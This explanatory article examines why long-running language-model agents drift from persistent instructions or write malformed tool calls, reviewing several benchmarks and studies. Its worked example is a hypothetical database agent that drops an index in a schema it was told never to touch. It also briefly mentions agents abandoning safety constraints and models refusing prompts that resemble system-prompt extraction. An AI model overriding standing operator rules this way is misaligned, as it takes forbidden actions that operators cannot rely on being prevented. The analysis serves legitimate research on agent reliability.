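# Forgotten instructions and output-format errors in long runs of language-model agents

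## How a language-model agent runs and how it is trained

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes text, and the program checks it for a request to use a tool, such as a database query or a shell command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model will read next, and calls the model again. Companies use agents to repair software, search the web and administer computer systems, and a single job can take hundreds of steps. Two failures recur in runs that long. The agent stops following an instruction it received at the start, or it writes a tool request that the program cannot read. Both result from how the loop feeds text to the model and how developers train the model to work in it.

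### Tokens, context and the system prompt

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model draws one using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the context can hold. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a window of 256K tokens, enough for perhaps 190,000 English words. Tool results fill this space fast. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) lists sessions that outgrow the window as one of the basic problems of any long-running coding agent. When that happens, the program has to shorten the older text, for instance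 by compaction, which replaces it with a summary.

The context usually opens with a system prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a first message of instructions that the user neither writes nor sees. For an agent, the opening text also lists the tools and the arguments each one takes. The user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and the tool results come after it. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, with special marker tokens between the messages, and has no separate store for rules.

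### Three turns of a database agent

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways agents fail on long tasks. In one database case, the user says "never touch the payments schema" (a schema is a named group of tables). Later, during a cleanup, the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables, a lookup structure that speeds up queries but takes up disk space.

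Suppose a company runs such an agent with two rules in its system prompt. The first is the ban on the payments schema, and the second requires the agent to answer each turn with exactly one tool call in JSON, a common notation for structured data in which braces enclose named fields. Both are persistent constraints, which means they apply on every later turn until someone changes or withdraws them. The agent has one tool, `run_sql`, which sends a query to the database. The program ends the run when enough disk space is free or after fifty turns.

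On the first turn the context holds the system prompt and one message from the user, who wants the agent to free disk space by removing unused indexes. The model writes:

```
{"name": "run_sql", "arguments": {"query": "SELECT schemaname, indexrelname FROM pg_stat_user_indexes WHERE idx_scan = 0"}}
```

This is a well-formed tool call. The parser, the code that turns the model's text into an executable request, finds a known tool name and the one argument the tool needs. The database returns two unused indexes, `reports.old_totals_idx` and `payments.refund_date_idx`. One turn consists of a model output and the result returned for it.

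On the second turn the context holds the system prompt, the user's message, the first call and the list of indexes. The model writes:

```
{"name": "run_sql", "arguments": {"query": "DROP INDEX reports.old_totals_idx"}
```

The query is harmless, but the last brace is missing. Nothing reaches the database, and the parser returns an error instead:

```
{"error": "Invalid JSON: missing closing brace. No query ran."}
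```

On the third turn the context holds everything so far, including the broken call and the error message. The model writes:

```
{"name": "run_sql", "arguments": {"query": "DROP INDEX reports.old_totals_idx, payments.refund_date_idx"}}
```

The call is correctly formatted, so the parser accepts it and the database drops both indexes, including one in the forbidden schema. The rule was still in the context, a few hundred tokens earlier. A real agent would seldom break a rule this early in a run. The complete run, from the first instruction to the last result, is called a rollout or, in much of the literature, a trajectory.

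The required format for a tool call differs between systems. *DualSQL* (2026), which trains agents to turn questions into database queries, requires a JSON string with a valid tool name and valid arguments. The agents of Zhang and colleagues write their calls with tags instead. An error message does not guarantee that the model will correct a malformed call. In one rollout from Zhang and colleagues' training logs, the model shortened "parameter" to "param" in a tag. The parser returned an error saying that it allows only complete parameter blocks, but the model tried other incorrect variants. By the end, the parser had rejected 65 outputs in 130 turns.

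Programs also react to a broken call in different ways. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) tested 13 malformed outputs on the public frameworks that developers use to train agents. When the parser finds no call, two frameworks end the run and grade the work as it stands, while two others return a message and continue, as in the database example. Some parsers repair a flawed call and execute it without reporting the error. A deployed system can prevent bad syntax through constrained decoding, which Lambert mentions and in which the program lets the model choose only tokens that keep the JSON valid. This would have supplied the missing brace on the second turn of the database example, but it would not have helped with the payments index on the third.

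### How earlier text reaches the next token

The rule at the top of the context can affect the third query only through attention, the operation by which a model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. At each position, the model computes a score for every token up to that point. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. It then combines the information held at those tokens in proportion to their weights.

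If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, even though its score has not changed, because the new token gets an equal share. A large model computes many separate weightings in each of its layers, so no single number measures how much weight a rule gets.

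### Training by example

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model continues whatever text it receives, but it has not yet been taught to answer in a fixed format. Developers usually teach the format by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example outputs and adjust the model's weights to make each token of an example more probable, given the text before it. The prompt provides context, but the model is not trained to predict it.

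SFT tends to train agents one step at a time. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, split each example conversation into single steps and trained on those. The model learns to write each reply from a history supplied by the example. If the examples contain no mistakes, the model gets no practice at continuing after it makes a broken tool call.

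Further training changes the model, and developers measure how much with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, they have the new model write some text, subtract each token's log probability under the old model from its log probability under the new one, and average the differences. The result is zero if the models are identical and large if the new model often writes tokens that were very unlikely under the old one. Lambert notes that a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the training score to keep the model close to its starting point, but recipes for reasoning models often omit this penalty.

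### Learning from whole rollouts

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses no example outputs. The model attempts the task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training uses that reward to make what the model did more or less likely. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. According to Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, agents differ from ordinary chat models mainly in what an attempt involves. A chat model writes one answer and gets a score, while an agent writes many outputs, with tool results in between, and often receives a reward only at the end of the rollout. In the database example, the grader might check the free disk space when the run stops and give a reward of 1 if it meets the target and 0 if not.

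A reward of 1 says little by itself, since the task may have been easy. So developers run several rollouts of the same task, each on its own copy of the database, and compare them. The advantage is how much better a rollout scored than comparable rollouts. One common way to compute it is leave-one-out, which *Back to Basics* (2024) took over from earlier work by Kool and colleagues and applied to language models:

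advantage of a rollout = its reward − the average reward of the other rollouts

Suppose four rollouts earn the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. For each success, the other three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = +0.67. For each failure, the other three rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which average 2/3, so its advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. Leaving out the rollout's own reward makes the average independent of that rollout, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

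The rarer a result is within its group, the further its advantage is from zero. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −0.33. *Long-MDR* (2026) points out that if all the rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model can't learn anything from the rewards. Zhang and colleagues used eight rollouts for each of 32 tasks, or 256 rollouts per model update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method related to leave-one-out, subtracts the average reward of the whole group and then divides by the standard deviation. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for agents. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

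The update applies the advantage to the tokens one by one:

change in the model's weights ∝ advantage × (the direction that makes this token more probable)

A positive advantage raises the probability of the token in that context, and a negative one lowers it. The sum excludes tool results because the model did not write them. In both leave-one-out and GRPO, every token the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a variant that averages rewards over turns, so that long rollouts count for more, but this variant also gives all of a rollout's tokens the same advantage.

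Suppose the three-turn rollout frees enough disk space and is one of the two successes. The sensible first query, the call with the missing brace, and the call that dropped an index in the payments schema all get the same +0.67. If another rollout left that schema alone and wrote correct JSON throughout but freed too little space, all its tokens get −0.67. *TRACE* (2026) describes the general limitation that a reward at the end can rank a successful rollout above a failed one but does not distinguish the useful tool calls in a rollout from the harmful ones.

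Much of this noise cancels out over many rollouts. If broken calls appear as often in failures as in successes, the updates that make them more likely roughly balance those that make them less likely. But then training doesn't steadily discourage broken calls either, and in any one group of four or eight rollouts the net effect can be to reinforce them. *DualSQL* warns that rewarding correct rollouts that contain format errors risks reinforcing the errors, which is one reason some developers add a penalty for bad format. Silent repair has a similar effect. *Arctic-SWE* found that some frameworks train on the model's original tokens even after the parser has repaired the call, so a success reinforces the flawed version.

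The equal share is usual, but some methods train a second model, a critic, to estimate an advantage for each token separately. Wolfe quotes the developers of the model GLM-5.2, who switched to a critic because compaction had split their longest rollouts into varying numbers of pieces, which made comparison within a group awkward. A critic can in principle give the missing brace a different value from the query around it, if it has learned to tell them apart.

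The database agent made two kinds of error. It violated a constraint when it dropped the payments index. Because the JSON was valid, only a check against the rule itself could have caught this. The missing brace was a format error. Although the query was permitted, a parser could reject the call without any information about payments.

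## What it means for an agent to forget an instruction

The operator of the database agent would probably have complained that it "forgot" the rule when it dropped an index in the payments schema. Researchers use "forget" for at least three different failures. Instruction loss means that the text of the rule is no longer in the context, because the program cut off old messages or replaced them with a summary. Behavioural drift means that the model can still state the rule when asked but no longer follows it. Weight-level forgetting happens before the run starts, when training on new data destroys an ability that the model had. "Catastrophic forgetting" is the traditional name for weight-level forgetting, but some recent work on agents uses it for behavioural drift, so readers can't tell from the name alone which failure an author measured.

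### Three checks on the database agent

If the agent drops the payments index on turn 40 of a run, an engineer with the logs and a copy of the model can find out which kind of failure it was.

The engineer first reads the exact text the program sent to the model on turn 40. If the ban on the payments schema isn't there, this is instruction loss, and any model could have obeyed the rule only by luck. A summary needs careful reading, because it may keep the rule in a weaker form, such as "avoid the payments tables where possible".

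If the ban is still in the context, the engineer copies the run from just before the bad query and asks the model, in the copy, to list the rules in force. Asking in the original run might change the next query, because an answer that repeats the ban would put the rule back among the most recent tokens. If the model lists the ban in the copy but drops the index in the original, it had access to the rule and didn't apply it.

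That still isn't enough to establish drift, since the model might have broken the rule on turn 1 too. So the engineer starts a fresh run with the rule and a request likely to make the model break it straight away. If the model follows the rule here but breaks it on turn 40, its behaviour has drifted. If it breaks the rule in the fresh run, the engineer repeats that run with the version of the model from before its latest training. If the old version passes, that suggests weight-level forgetting. If both versions fail, the model may never have been able to follow the rule. Each check needs several repetitions because models sample their outputs.

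| Failure | Is the rule in the context? | Can the model state it in a copy of the run? | Does the model obey it in a fresh run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction loss | No | No | Yes |
| Behavioural drift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight-level forgetting | Yes | Perhaps | No, but its earlier version does |

None of the definitions covers the case where the rule is in the context but the model can't state it. This can happen in long contexts, because attention may give an early rule too little weight even when someone asks the model for it directly. Whether training on agent tasks causes weight-level forgetting is a separate question, and answering it requires experiments that compare a model before and after training.

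### How many failed runs involve forgetting

Wang and colleagues, whose payments example is the basis for the database agent, published the benchmark HORIZON in April 2026 to find out why agents fail as tasks get longer. They started from tasks that a model could already solve and lengthened them by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet attempted tasks in four domains: web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Of the 3,132 attempts, 1,995 failed. A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories: environment changes, misread instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, catastrophic forgetting, accumulated errors and memory limits.

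In their main table, Wang and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" for rules that are still in the context but have no effect. For instance, a shopping agent first filters for new items and much later puts a "renewed" one in the cart. They put cases in which the program truncated or summarised the text under memory limits. These two categories match the difference between behavioural drift and instruction loss fairly well. The definitions in their appendix blur the distinction, because there forgetting can also come from a limited context window or from constraints that "drift out of active context". The embodied examples don't involve constraints. In one, an agent playing Minecraft has learned to craft wood and stone tools but doesn't apply that knowledge when it needs iron ones.

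Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and catastrophic forgetting are the dominant bottlenecks. Their numbers bear this out for planning errors, which make up 64.9% of the GPT model's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together account for 27.5% in their overall chart. The breakdown by model gives lower figures: 20.8% of GPT's failures and 6.6% of Claude's for the same three categories. Memory limits alone take up 18.3% and 2.2%. This leaves at most 2.5% and 4.4% for forgetting, and false assumptions have to fit into that remainder too. Over all 1,995 failures, forgetting can therefore explain about 66, or 3%. (The two sets of figures also disagree with each other, since the model breakdown implies about 15% for the three categories together, not 27.5%.)

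The true share could be higher than 3%, because some failures fit more than one category. Wang and colleagues labelled their example failures using a published rule that checks whether an action violated an explicit constraint before checking whether the agent dropped an earlier one. Under that order, the payments index would count as a misread instruction. If the judge model followed the same order, it put some forgetting in the instruction category, which holds 16.5% of Claude's failures. Even then, forgetting wouldn't be the dominant type of failure. The breakdowns also don't show whether its share grows with task length, because they sort failures only by domain and model.

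The agreement figures are respectable but rest on little data. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 between two expert annotators and 0.84 between the judge model and one human, each measured on 40 failed rollouts. If forgetting causes 3% of failures, a typical sample of 40 contains one or two cases, far too few to show whether raters can recognise it reliably.

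Wang and colleagues also offer an incident from practice, which they call "Policy Override", in which an email agent has orders never to respond to requests from external domains, handles hundreds of turns of routine mail, and then answers a polite outsider. It is not evidence that drift occurs in deployed agents, because the study they attribute it to contains no such case. In that study, *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and shell access. It describes sixteen case studies, and the project's website, Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), lists them all by name. The list includes several other incidents that Wang and colleagues cite, among them the "Forwarded Inbox" and the "Infinite Loop", but nothing that resembles Policy Override. The incident also fits the study's setup poorly, because the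 agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework that inserts their instruction files into the context on every turn, so a rule in those files wouldn't be hundreds of turns back.

### Asking for the rule in one copy and testing it in another

A judge who reads a finished log can see that the agent broke a rule, but not whether the agent could have stated it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, built StateTrack-Bench to measure both whether a model follows an instruction and whether it can state it. Each dialogue sets one persistent constraint, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. The user then asks related questions that never repeat the constraint but make it awkward to follow, such as a request for the pros and cons of several approaches. At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, the conversation splits into two copies. In one, the user asks the model to list its active instructions.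 In the other, the user asks the next ordinary question, and a judge scores the answer.

The five kinds of constraint are numerical limits, output formats, personas, facts to remember, and conditional rules. Seven models each answered 125 probes, 25 for each kind, for a total of 875 scored answers. The test uses chat dialogues without tools, so it examines the mechanism of drift more than the conditions an agent works under.

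For each probe, let r be 1 if the model states the rule correctly and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if its answer obeys the rule and 0 if not. With N probes, the two possible mismatches are:

SIC⁺ = (number of probes with r = 1 and b = 0) / N

SIC⁻ = (number of probes with r = 0 and b = 1) / N

SIC stands for "State Integrity Collapse", Zhu and Yuan's name for the gap between stating a rule and obeying it. SIC⁺ is the rate of what they call behavioural drift, in which the model states the rule but doesn't follow it. SIC⁻ is the rate of what they call declarative fade, in which the model follows a rule it fails to state. Their sum is the average of |r − b|. Comparing r and b within each probe catches mismatches that averages can hide. If a model states and obeys the rule in six of ten probes, only states it in two, and only obeys it in two, average recall and average obedience are both 80%. The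 difference between these averages is zero, but SIC⁺ and SIC⁻ are each 20%.

The main score, strict joint retention, is the percentage of answers that obey the rule and also do what the user has just asked. It ranges from 62.4% to 100%:

| Model | Failures | Failures with the rule recalled | Retention, all turns (%) | Turn 3 (%) | Turn 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 47 | 43 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 54.0 |
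| Claude-Sonnet-4-6 | 12 | 10 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 6 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 5 | 95.2 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 5 | 4 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 | 2 | 98.4 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule in the other copy. Most of the models seldom broke a rule, so these 70 cases make up only 8.0% of all probes, and 43 of them came from Gemini-3.1-Pro. Without that model, recall was intact in 27 of 32 failures (84.4%), and those 27 cases make up 3.6% of the remaining probes.

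Up to turn 12, the benchmark shows that models can state a rule and still break it, but there is little sign that they drift from the rules over time. Average retention was 90.9% at turn 3, 91.9% at turn 5, 90.7% at turn 7, 91.4% at turn 10 and 90.0% at turn 12. Without Gemini, the average rises slightly, from 95.3% to 96.0%. Nearly as many answers failed at turn 3 as at turn 12, so most of the failures can't be due to the length of the dialogue. The benchmark has no probe at turn 1, so it can't show whether the models ever followed these rules.

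The evidence for drift is stronger in longer runs. On 40 scenarios that continued to turn 50, DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 100% at turn 12 to 95.0% at turn 50, GPT-5.4 from 96.0% to 82.5%, and Gemini from 54.0% to 32.5%. A further check tested the six models other than Gemini on twelve scenarios with numerical, format or logical rules. They obeyed the rules in 94.4% of probes at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. There were only 72 probes at each depth, so the drop from turn 12 to turn 50 is a difference of three answers. *SEQUOR* (2026), a larger benchmark of 1,400 conversations with 50 turns each, reports that accuracy declines with length in all its settings, so StateTrack-Bench's averages may be flat partly because it stops early.

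### Doubts about the scores

The 88.6% may include answers that broke no rule, because strict joint retention also counts an answer as a failure if it obeys the constraint but handles the user's request badly. Zhu and Yuan scored the two parts separately on 70 extra outputs. Of these, 57 obeyed the rule and 40 passed on both counts, so the model had followed the rule in 17 of the 30 failures. If the main scores have a similar mix, the number of recalled-but-violated cases is much too high. However, the judge prompt in their appendix covers only the constraint, which would avoid the problem but contradicts their description of the score.

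Recall is also hard to measure. In the main audit, Gemini could state the rule in 43 of its 47 failures. Among the 70 extra outputs, it stated the rule in none of ten cases, and Claude-Sonnet-4-6 did so in one of ten. These low counts may come from refusals, since in one published example Claude obeyed the rule and then refused to state it. The recall question asks the model to reproduce all its instructions, which closely resembles an attempt to extract a confidential system prompt. Such a refusal counts as r = 0 and inflates SIC⁻, even though the model has not forgotten the rule.

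Zhu and Yuan also report that rules requiring exactness (numbers, formats, logic) fail more often than personas and facts, but they give two conflicting sets of averages. Retention is 85.5% for formats and 95.2% for personas in the first set, and 91.4% and 89.7% in the second. Only the second set matches the 79 failures, and there the pattern mostly disappears. Each category also has only 25 probes per model, so one answer changes a score by four points.

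The main judge was GPT-5.4, which was also one of the seven models under test. Zhu and Yuan write that no model judged itself, but their appendix reports how GPT-5.4 scored its own outputs. This probably had little effect on the results. Claude-Sonnet-4-6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro rescored 200 outputs, agreed closely with GPT-5.4 and ranked the models identically. GPT-5.4 favoured its own family by 1.2 points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

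### Restating the rule on every turn

Supplying a rule's text again helped, even though a model can recite a rule and still break it. In Zhu and Yuan's remedy, structured state anchoring, the program puts a block with the active rules in front of each turn, words each rule as a condition that the program can check, and checks every answer, allowing up to two retries. At turn 12, this raised Gemini's retention by 24.4 points, from 54.0% to 78.4%. The gains were smaller for Claude (8.0 points), GPT-5.4 (3.2) and Qwen (2.4), which all started higher.

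Restating the rules accounts for only part of the gain. A plain reminder brought Gemini to 65.6%. Averaged over the models, the block of rules recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used about 13% more tokens. The checkable wording recovered another 14%, and the checks with retries recovered the remaining 24%. The rule was in the context all along, so the benefit of the block suggests that a rule's position or prominence also matters.

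An out-of-date block can also do harm. Zhu and Yuan changed or withdrew the rule in 35 dialogues. Given only the dialogue, the models enforced the old rule once. They enforced it 26 times when the block still contained it, and never when the program had updated the block. An agent with anchoring therefore needs a reliable record of which rules are in force, as does a program that compacts the context when it writes its summary.

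### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the user lifts a ban on the payments schema on turn 20, but the agent still refuses to touch it on turn 30. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) contrasts this error, in which an agent keeps following a revoked instruction, with the failure to follow an instruction that is still in force. The error in the example is called "revocation inertia". According to *StateWise* (2026), its rate in one model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.01 to 0.40 as the number of constraints grew. The definition of behavioural drift covers this case if the withdrawal itself counts as an instruction that the model can state and fail to follow. In an example from *StateWise*, a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote out the current rules correctly on 92% of turns, including which ones the user had withdrawn, yet it acted on withdrawn rules more than twice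 as often as the original model.

A model can do worse after a user suggests a change to the task, even if the user then rejects the change. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), scores were 5.55 points lower when users suggested a change and accepted it than in dialogues with no suggestion, and 8.06 points lower when they rejected it. The recall question must be limited to the rules now in force, since a model could pass a looser test by listing everything the user ever mentioned.

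Two instructions can also conflict. If the only unused indexes left are in the payments schema, the database agent can't both free the disk space and obey the ban. Dropping an index then reflects a choice between instructions, perhaps a bad one, and the model may have been aware of the ban when it made that choice. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, deliberately created this kind of tension. Seven models wrote research proposals under fixed constraints, such as a budget, while the user kept asking for more novelty or another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the models to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, and they did so with 97.3% accuracy. Yet the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints and still failed to comply ranged from 7.9% to 93.4% across models with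 Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as judge. With Opus as judge, most of these cases involved constraints that the proposal had stretched rather than plainly broken.

The conversations had six turns and filled at most 6.3% of the context window, so instruction loss can't be the explanation. Kruthof leaves open how much of the effect is drift from the original brief and how much is adaptation to the latest request. In a control condition where the user only wrote "Continue", adherence was about a third of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 4. The same control works for the database agent. If it respects the ban once the engineer removes the pressure to free more space, the competing goal caused the violation rather than the number of turns.

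Other rules apply only at a particular moment. The operator might tell the agent to finish the run with a list of every index it dropped. The agent can't break this rule during the first 49 of 50 turns, so a score that averages over turns would give 98% to an agent that never writes the list. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that models also follow such rules less reliably when they have another task to do. Three models received a formatting instruction together with an unrelated task, and a program checked the replies. When the task was an arithmetic problem, obedience to rules about the end of the reply fell by up to 50 percentage points, while the models mostly kept obeying bans on certain words or on commas. The test used only six prompts for each type of rule, so the exact sizes are uncertain, and it covered only single replies, so long runs may differ. Mittal's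 explanation is that a ban applies at every token, whereas a rule about the ending has to take effect after hundreds of tokens of other text. In an agent's run, though, a ban can also go many turns without being relevant. When the agent has no reason to touch the payments schema, it obeys a ban on doing so whether or not the ban influences it, so only turns that give it a reason to break the ban show whether the ban still has an effect.

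The hardest case to detect is a rule that the model misinterpreted from the start. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told to change file permissions "except those of mine" but changed them for every file. The database agent could make a similar mistake. Dropping an index alters no row in the payments tables, so a model might interpret "never touch the payments schema" as protecting only the data. It would recite the ban perfectly in the copied run, and the error would look like a clear case of drift. Also asking the model in the copied run whether this particular query would break the rule would expose the misunderstanding.

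The fresh run also catches such cases, along with rules that exceed the model's abilities. In a small coding trial, Kruthof found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could restate its constraints but failed to comply with them in 16 of 20 runs under pressure. It also failed in 19 of 20 runs with a single request, so the failures under pressure are not good evidence of drift. When Zhu and Yuan tested numerical rules at turn 50, the six models other than Gemini could state the rules every time but broke them in five of 24 probes. All five rules required the model to count something in its own reply, such as the number of words, so the models may have miscounted rather than forgotten the rules.

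## How compliance changes as an interaction gets longer

As a run gets longer, compliance with a rule could fall a little on every turn, drop suddenly, or sink to some level and stay there. The pattern affects what an operator can do about it. Ending every run at turn 25 would help if the agent became unreliable at turn 30, but not if most of the loss in compliance came in the first few turns.

### One coding rule and 16,050 functions

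Many software projects contain an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads when it starts work. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) added a rule to this file that every new or changed function must begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked through 1,650 sessions on two codebases, and a program checked all 16,050 functions. In sessions without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so wherever it appeared, the agent was following the rule.

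McMillan had planned to study how the instruction file affects compliance, and varied its length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect. Compliance depended more on how many functions the agent had already written. On average, each additional function was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance (odds ratio 0.944).

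The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. If the agent adds the comment to a function with a probability of 80%, the odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. For the next function, the odds are 4 × 0.944 = 3.78, so the probability is 3.78 / 4.78, or 79.1%, a drop of less than one percentage point. Ten steps multiply the odds by 0.944¹⁰ = 0.56 and lower the probability to 69%. Twenty steps lower it to 56%.

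Compliance fell over the first three functions, stayed roughly level until about the fifteenth, and then rose a little, so the real curve was not this smooth. The odds ratio also differed between tasks. It was 0.831 when the agent built an analytics page and 0.955 when it reworked a sidebar, but 1.005 when it added a login system, which is indistinguishable from no change.

McMillan attributes most of the late rise in compliance to a change in what the agent was writing. Functions written late were more often in page and layout files, where compliance was high throughout. In component files, which hold reusable parts of the interface, compliance kept falling, from 98% to 66% to 14% over the three stages of the analytics task. The login task fits this explanation less well. Compliance in its component files fell from 90% to 55% and then rose to 84%, so the agent recovered within one type of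 file.

In the main analysis, the agent left out the comment at least once in 756 of 1,150 sessions, and the median first omission came at the fourth function. The overall rate understates how common omissions were in longer sessions, because two of the five tasks needed only one or two functions. Those two tasks produced about 82 omissions between them, so at least about 674 of the 690 sessions on the other three tasks contained one. After its first omission, the agent still added the comment to 55.0% of functions, so it usually hadn't stopped following the rule permanently. The average curve alone couldn't have shown this, because sessions that each stop complying abruptly at different points also average out to a smooth slope.

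McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so it needs a fresh replication. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the estimate is about 15 standard errors from zero and the slope had the same direction on the second codebase and with a second model. The cause is less certain, because later functions differ in kind from earlier ones and McMillan did not vary the kind of function independently of its order. The sessions were also short, with one user request and a median of 14 turns.

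### Fifty turns of chat

*SEQUOR* measures compliance over more turns, though in chat without tools. Its rules come from real conversations (one requires all responses to be snarky), and a judge model scores each of 50 replies. Averaged over eleven models, accuracy fell by 26% from the first reply to the last when the user gave one rule at the start. It fell by 38% with three rules at the start, and by 63% when rules were added one at a time, up to three. The 63% drop is partly due to the task getting harder, because those conversations begin with one rule and end with three. But even after the third rule was added, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had three rules from the start, so adding rules one at a time seems to reduce accuracy in itself.

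The curves show both gradual decline and sudden changes. Accuracy dropped noticeably whenever the user added a rule. When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A model can evidently still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, so much of the decline must depend on how long ago the user gave the rule. The conversation's total length may matter too, since accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than at the beginning.

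Some of the 26% drop could be instruction loss. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the program cut off the oldest messages, and in the one-rule conversations the rule was in the first message. A mixed setting, in which the user adds and replaces rules at random, avoids this problem because every active rule appears within the last 15 turns, but accuracy still fell by 27%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy fell by at most 12% in the one-rule, replacement and mixed settings, but by 25% with three rules from the start and 40% with rules added one by one.

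### Whether the decline levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They measured the KL divergence between a model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. In one test, models had to write three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a more conversational style. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated within a band.

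To estimate where it would settle, they fitted a line to the changes from one turn to the next:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below, and the expected change at −a/b is zero. With a = 4 and b = −0.2, that level is 20, and the expected change is a rise of 2 at a divergence of 10 and a fall of 1 at a divergence of 25. For Llama-3.1-8B, Dongre and colleagues estimated the level at 20.4 without reminders of the goal and 17.6 when the program inserted them.

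A negative b is weak evidence of levelling off. The measurements are noisy, and a lower reading usually follows an unusually high one even if the underlying value is slowly rising. Ten turns are too few to distinguish levelling off from a slow rise. In the longer conversations of *SEQUOR*, accuracy with a single rule decreased consistently over 50 turns. Distance from GPT-4.1 also isn't a count of broken rules. Compliance can level off and still be poor, as when an agent breaks a rule on half of its turns from turn 5 until the end of the run.

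Current agents work for much longer than these tests last. The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. But an agent can complete such a task without following all its instructions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) isolates runs in which the agent completes the task, but an earlier safety constraint that still applies no longer governs its actions.

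### Rules that lapse within a single reply

Compliance can also decline without any further turns, when a single message includes more work. In Mittal's tests, three models obeyed 86% to 89% of formatting rules given alone, but 67% to 72% when the same message also included five arithmetic problems. However, two of the three models complied more often with three problems than with one.

Mittal then read 187 replies in which a model had done the extra task correctly but broken a rule that it followed without that task, and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

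| Mechanism | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | 55 | The model avoids commas in a rewritten sentence, as the user asked, but uses two in its arithmetic |
| Structural abandonment | 51 | The user wants exactly three bullet points. The model lists three dog names, then sets out its arithmetic as four more list items |
| Terminal omission | 44 | The model ends a rap song with "Peace!" as required, then adds a news summary although nothing should follow |
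| Compartmentalisation | 19 | The whole reply should be in quotation marks. The model puts them around a speech and answers a trivia question outside them |
| Content or length | 18 | A reply lacks a required word or exceeds its word limit |

In the examples for the first four mechanisms, the model follows the rule in one part of the reply and breaks it in the next. Some of these failures may be disagreements about what the rule covers. The user asked for a song that ends with "Peace!" and no further words, then separately for a summary, so a careful human writer might also have applied the ban to the song alone. Agents can face the same ambiguity. If a user bans changes to the payments schema while asking for a cleanup, and later asks for a different job on the same database, the agent has to work out whether the ban still applies.

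Another of Mittal's experiments fits this interpretation. The prompt put the rule under a heading that called it important and ended by repeating that the model should follow all formatting instructions. Compliance rose to 90–100%. However, this prompt also dropped the original writing task, leaving only one task for the rule to cover, so the gain could come from the reminder, the clearer scope or the lighter workload.

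### Instructions that arrive in pieces

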